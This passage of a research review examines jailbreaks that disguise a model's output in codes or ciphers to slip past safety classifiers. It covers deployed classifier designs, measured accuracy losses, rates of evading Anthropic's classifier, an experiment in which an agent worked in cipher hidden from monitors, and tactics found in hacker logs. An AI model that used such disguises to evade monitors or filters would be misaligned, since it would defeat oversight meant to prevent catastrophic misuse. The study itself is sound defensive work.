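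Ball and colleagues show that some models exist for which filters that don't use the model's internals fail. They conclude that such filters cannot make a model safe, but an ordinary chat model may not be one of the models their proof covers. Their first result still resembles a real problem. Developers make filters weaker than the model to save compute, so attackers can look for codes that the model can follow but the filter can't. The theorems don't rule out linear probes, which use the model's internals, but they don't show that probes work either.

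### What developers have deployed

OpenAI also used a two-stage design in 2025. According to its GPT-5 system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, a fast classifier first checks whether the content is related to biology. Checks that need more computation follow only if it is. This design depends on the first stage recognising disguised biology, and it might miss an answer that discusses a biological process entirely in terms of luggage. The first stage of Anthropic's system detects jailbreak attempts instead.

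Anthropic now releases its most capable models in two forms. The system card for its June 2026 release (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model in a different configuration. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 1 September 2026).

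Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the classifiers look for harmful answers as well as requests to do restricted biology work. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms among legitimate biology users and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Sending those users to a weaker model disrupts their work less than a refusal would.

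## How much the disguise degrades the answer

A disguised answer is useful to an attacker only if it is still correct once decoded. Disguises often introduce mistakes because the model has to solve the problem and disguise its answer at the same time. These mistakes matter most for attackers without scientific training. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually can't check scientific claims themselves, so they need reliable answers.

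### Solving and encoding at once

Suppose a baker asks how much starter to add to 640 grams of flour at 15%. A model might write, "10% is 64 grams and 5% is 32 grams, so use 96 grams." Writing out the steps helps because the model can use each one to work out the next. If the baker asks for the whole reply in cipher, the model has to encode every step and then read its own cipher to continue. If it mistakenly encodes 64 as 46, every later step that uses that number will be wrong.

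*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study, *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), as finding that models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason when they had to write their reasoning in it. This suggests that the models understood the cipher but lost accuracy because they had to think in it. A model can avoid the problem by solving the question in plain language and encoding only the result, but a filter can read any plain working that appears in the answer.

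### Measuring the loss

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak degrades a harmful answer, because judging something like a weapon design takes an expert, and the researcher also needs to know how well the model would have done without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They made models refuse these questions through instructions or extra training. They also reworded math problems to sound dangerous, so that a model's existing safety training would block them. Then they jailbroke the models and graded the answers.

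They named the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax and defined it as a share of what the model could do before:

relative loss = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues measure accuracy only on the questions that the jailbroken model answers. Suppose a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right. After a jailbreak, it refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right, for an accuracy of 75%. The loss is (90 − 75) / 90, or about 17%. Zhu and colleagues divide by all the questions instead, which would make the jailbroken accuracy 45% and the loss 50%. Figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

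The eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested varied widely in how much they reduced accuracy. Attacks that used a second language model to rewrite the prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only slightly. None used a cipher. The most similar attack translated the prompt into another language, which reduced accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%.

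Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss for attacks closer to output obfuscation. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and it got 74.2% right. They then applied two attacks that scattered the question in pieces and disguised the output. Accuracy fell to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other:

(74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2 ≈ 56%

(74.2 − 49) / 74.2 ≈ 34%

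The first result is worse than it looks, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. The model kept only about 7 of the 49 percentage points by which it had beaten chance. Neither attack used a disguise that needs the prompt to decode it, so these figures don't show how much a private code such as the luggage sentence would reduce accuracy. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues more than the losses reassured them, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that degrade answers less.

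### More capable models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, through Anthropic's bug bounty or in expert testing organisations, and the rest came from published research. Nineteen used ciphers, and the researchers classed eight as output obfuscation. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five tests of biological knowledge and scientific reasoning.

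For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question, such as requesting a direct answer or an explanation first, and kept the best score. No single way was best more than about 20% of the time. They did the same for the undisguised questions, so the comparison is fair. But picking the best of ten requires an answer key, which an attacker with a harmful question doesn't have. Attackers could still tune their prompts on harmless questions, as the researchers did.

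The average relative loss in accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and the average accuracy with one.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
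| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step cloning problems) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |

CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two-thirds of the stronger model's loss. Without that test, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and encoding makes them much longer, with the median jailbreak adding nearly 16,000 tokens. Across all the tests, jailbreaks that added more tokens, including those without ciphers, tended to reduce accuracy more.

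Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that successful decoding correlated closely with correct answers, and that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement in Llama models ranging from 8 to 405 billion parameters. The results may differ because the attacks did. A cipher leaves the question intact for any model able to decode it. A second model that rewrites the prompt may damage the question, and a stronger target can't recover what is missing. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question, but it may not have complied.

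Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on tasks that required more reasoning. They estimated how much reasoning each test required by measuring how much each model improved on undisguised questions when it could reason before answering. The average gain was about 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Haiku 4.5 did not follow the pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question. Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in accuracy loss as mathematics problems got harder.

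These averages may be too low for output obfuscation. Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request without asking for a disguised answer, and Zhu and colleagues don't give a separate average for the eight output obfuscation jailbreaks. In half of the ten ways of asking, the model reasoned in one turn and then chose an option in response to a plain-language instruction. Picking a letter is also much easier than writing pages of instructions in code.

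### Longer tasks

A preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to that harder case. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, which worked as an agent, using tools and delegating to other agents. At first it decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain language, which a monitor could have read. They then gave it examples of coded work and told it to pass the code on to the other agents.

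Across nine jailbreaks, the average score fell by 40% from a baseline of 58.6%, while the same model lost 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice tests. Losses from the nine jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%, and the largest came from a jailbreak that used no cipher. The agent wrote only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns in cipher, depending on which cipher it used. The score might have fallen further if the agent had used the cipher in every turn, but it might also have fallen less if an attacker had spent longer adapting the jailbreak.

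Even a small loss per answer can matter in a long project. Sharma and colleagues modeled a project as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. With 20 steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the project succeeds 36% of the time. If a disguise lowers the chance to 90% per step, the project succeeds only 12% of the time. Real attackers can repeat a failed step if they can tell which one failed.

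### Cost against success

A disguise that preserves accuracy is useless to an attacker if the filter catches it. Zhu and colleagues applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and ran the resulting conversations through Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. They tested the three models that Anthropic protects with such classifiers.

Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded the classifier. Some complex ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One prompt-injection jailbreak reduced accuracy by only 10% to 14% and evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models. An automated attack of another kind evaded the classifier almost every time with almost no loss of accuracy.

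Each of the 25 prompts is worth 4 percentage points, so these rates are rough. A jailbreak that got through 13 times, or 52%, might have a true rate from about 30% to 70%. The rates also count every exchange that the classifier didn't block, so a reply too garbled to be useful could count as an evasion.

For the complex ciphers, the loss of accuracy may protect more than the blocking does. A user knows when an answer has been blocked and can try again, but may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

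Anthropic cited this loss in a May 2025 report on its safeguards, writing that "even successful jailbreaks can substantially degrade model capabilities". A year later, Zhu and colleagues concluded that safety cases, developers' arguments that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on this degradation. They recommend testing the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task before assuming any loss.

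That conclusion holds up despite gaps in the evidence. The tests covered only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of harmful ones, on the assumption that answer quality would fall by a similar amount. But attackers choose which jailbreak to use, so a developer can't rely on them choosing one that greatly degrades the answer.

### Grading a disguised answer

Free-form answers must be decoded before grading, and errors in decoding can distort the grade. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem. Sharma and colleagues used a language model as the decoder. If the decoder fails, a harmful answer may look like nonsense and the attack will seem weaker than it was. The decoder could also correct mistakes, making the answer seem better than the one the user received.

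A correctly decoded answer can still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues' grader looked for key phrases that unguarded models tended to use when answering the same question. Some attackers scored well by getting very long answers that happened to include enough of these phrases, and the researchers believed many of those answers were much less helpful than their scores indicated. An answer could also mention every expected step and still get the quantities wrong. These scores measure how much detail the attacker obtained, so they can't replace the accuracy tests.

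According to Anthropic, the grader in the February 2025 public demo refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. About 1% of the refused submissions on that question would have passed with extra decoding steps and a grader without safety training. Rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, so the refusals probably had little effect on the contest. Most of the affected users ran the grader again.

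### What attackers do in practice

Attackers who can get what they want without disguising the answer have no reason to accept a worse one. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs from criminals and other hackers. The logs came from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed them online by accident.

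Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Users usually claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the equipment they were targeting or were competing in a security contest. Some split risky work across several sessions and files. One group built a platform that described tasks in neutral verbs, so its agents carried them out with no indication of what they were for. These last two methods resemble reconstruction and word substitution, but they hide the purpose of a request and leave the answer in plain form.

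The logs concern cybercrime, mostly with coding tools, and provide little evidence of how people would attack the classifiers that guard against biological and chemical weapons. Claiming permission might persuade a model, but a classifier trained to block certain information can block it whatever the user claims. The sample may also over-represent careless attackers, since it consists of logs that people failed to protect.
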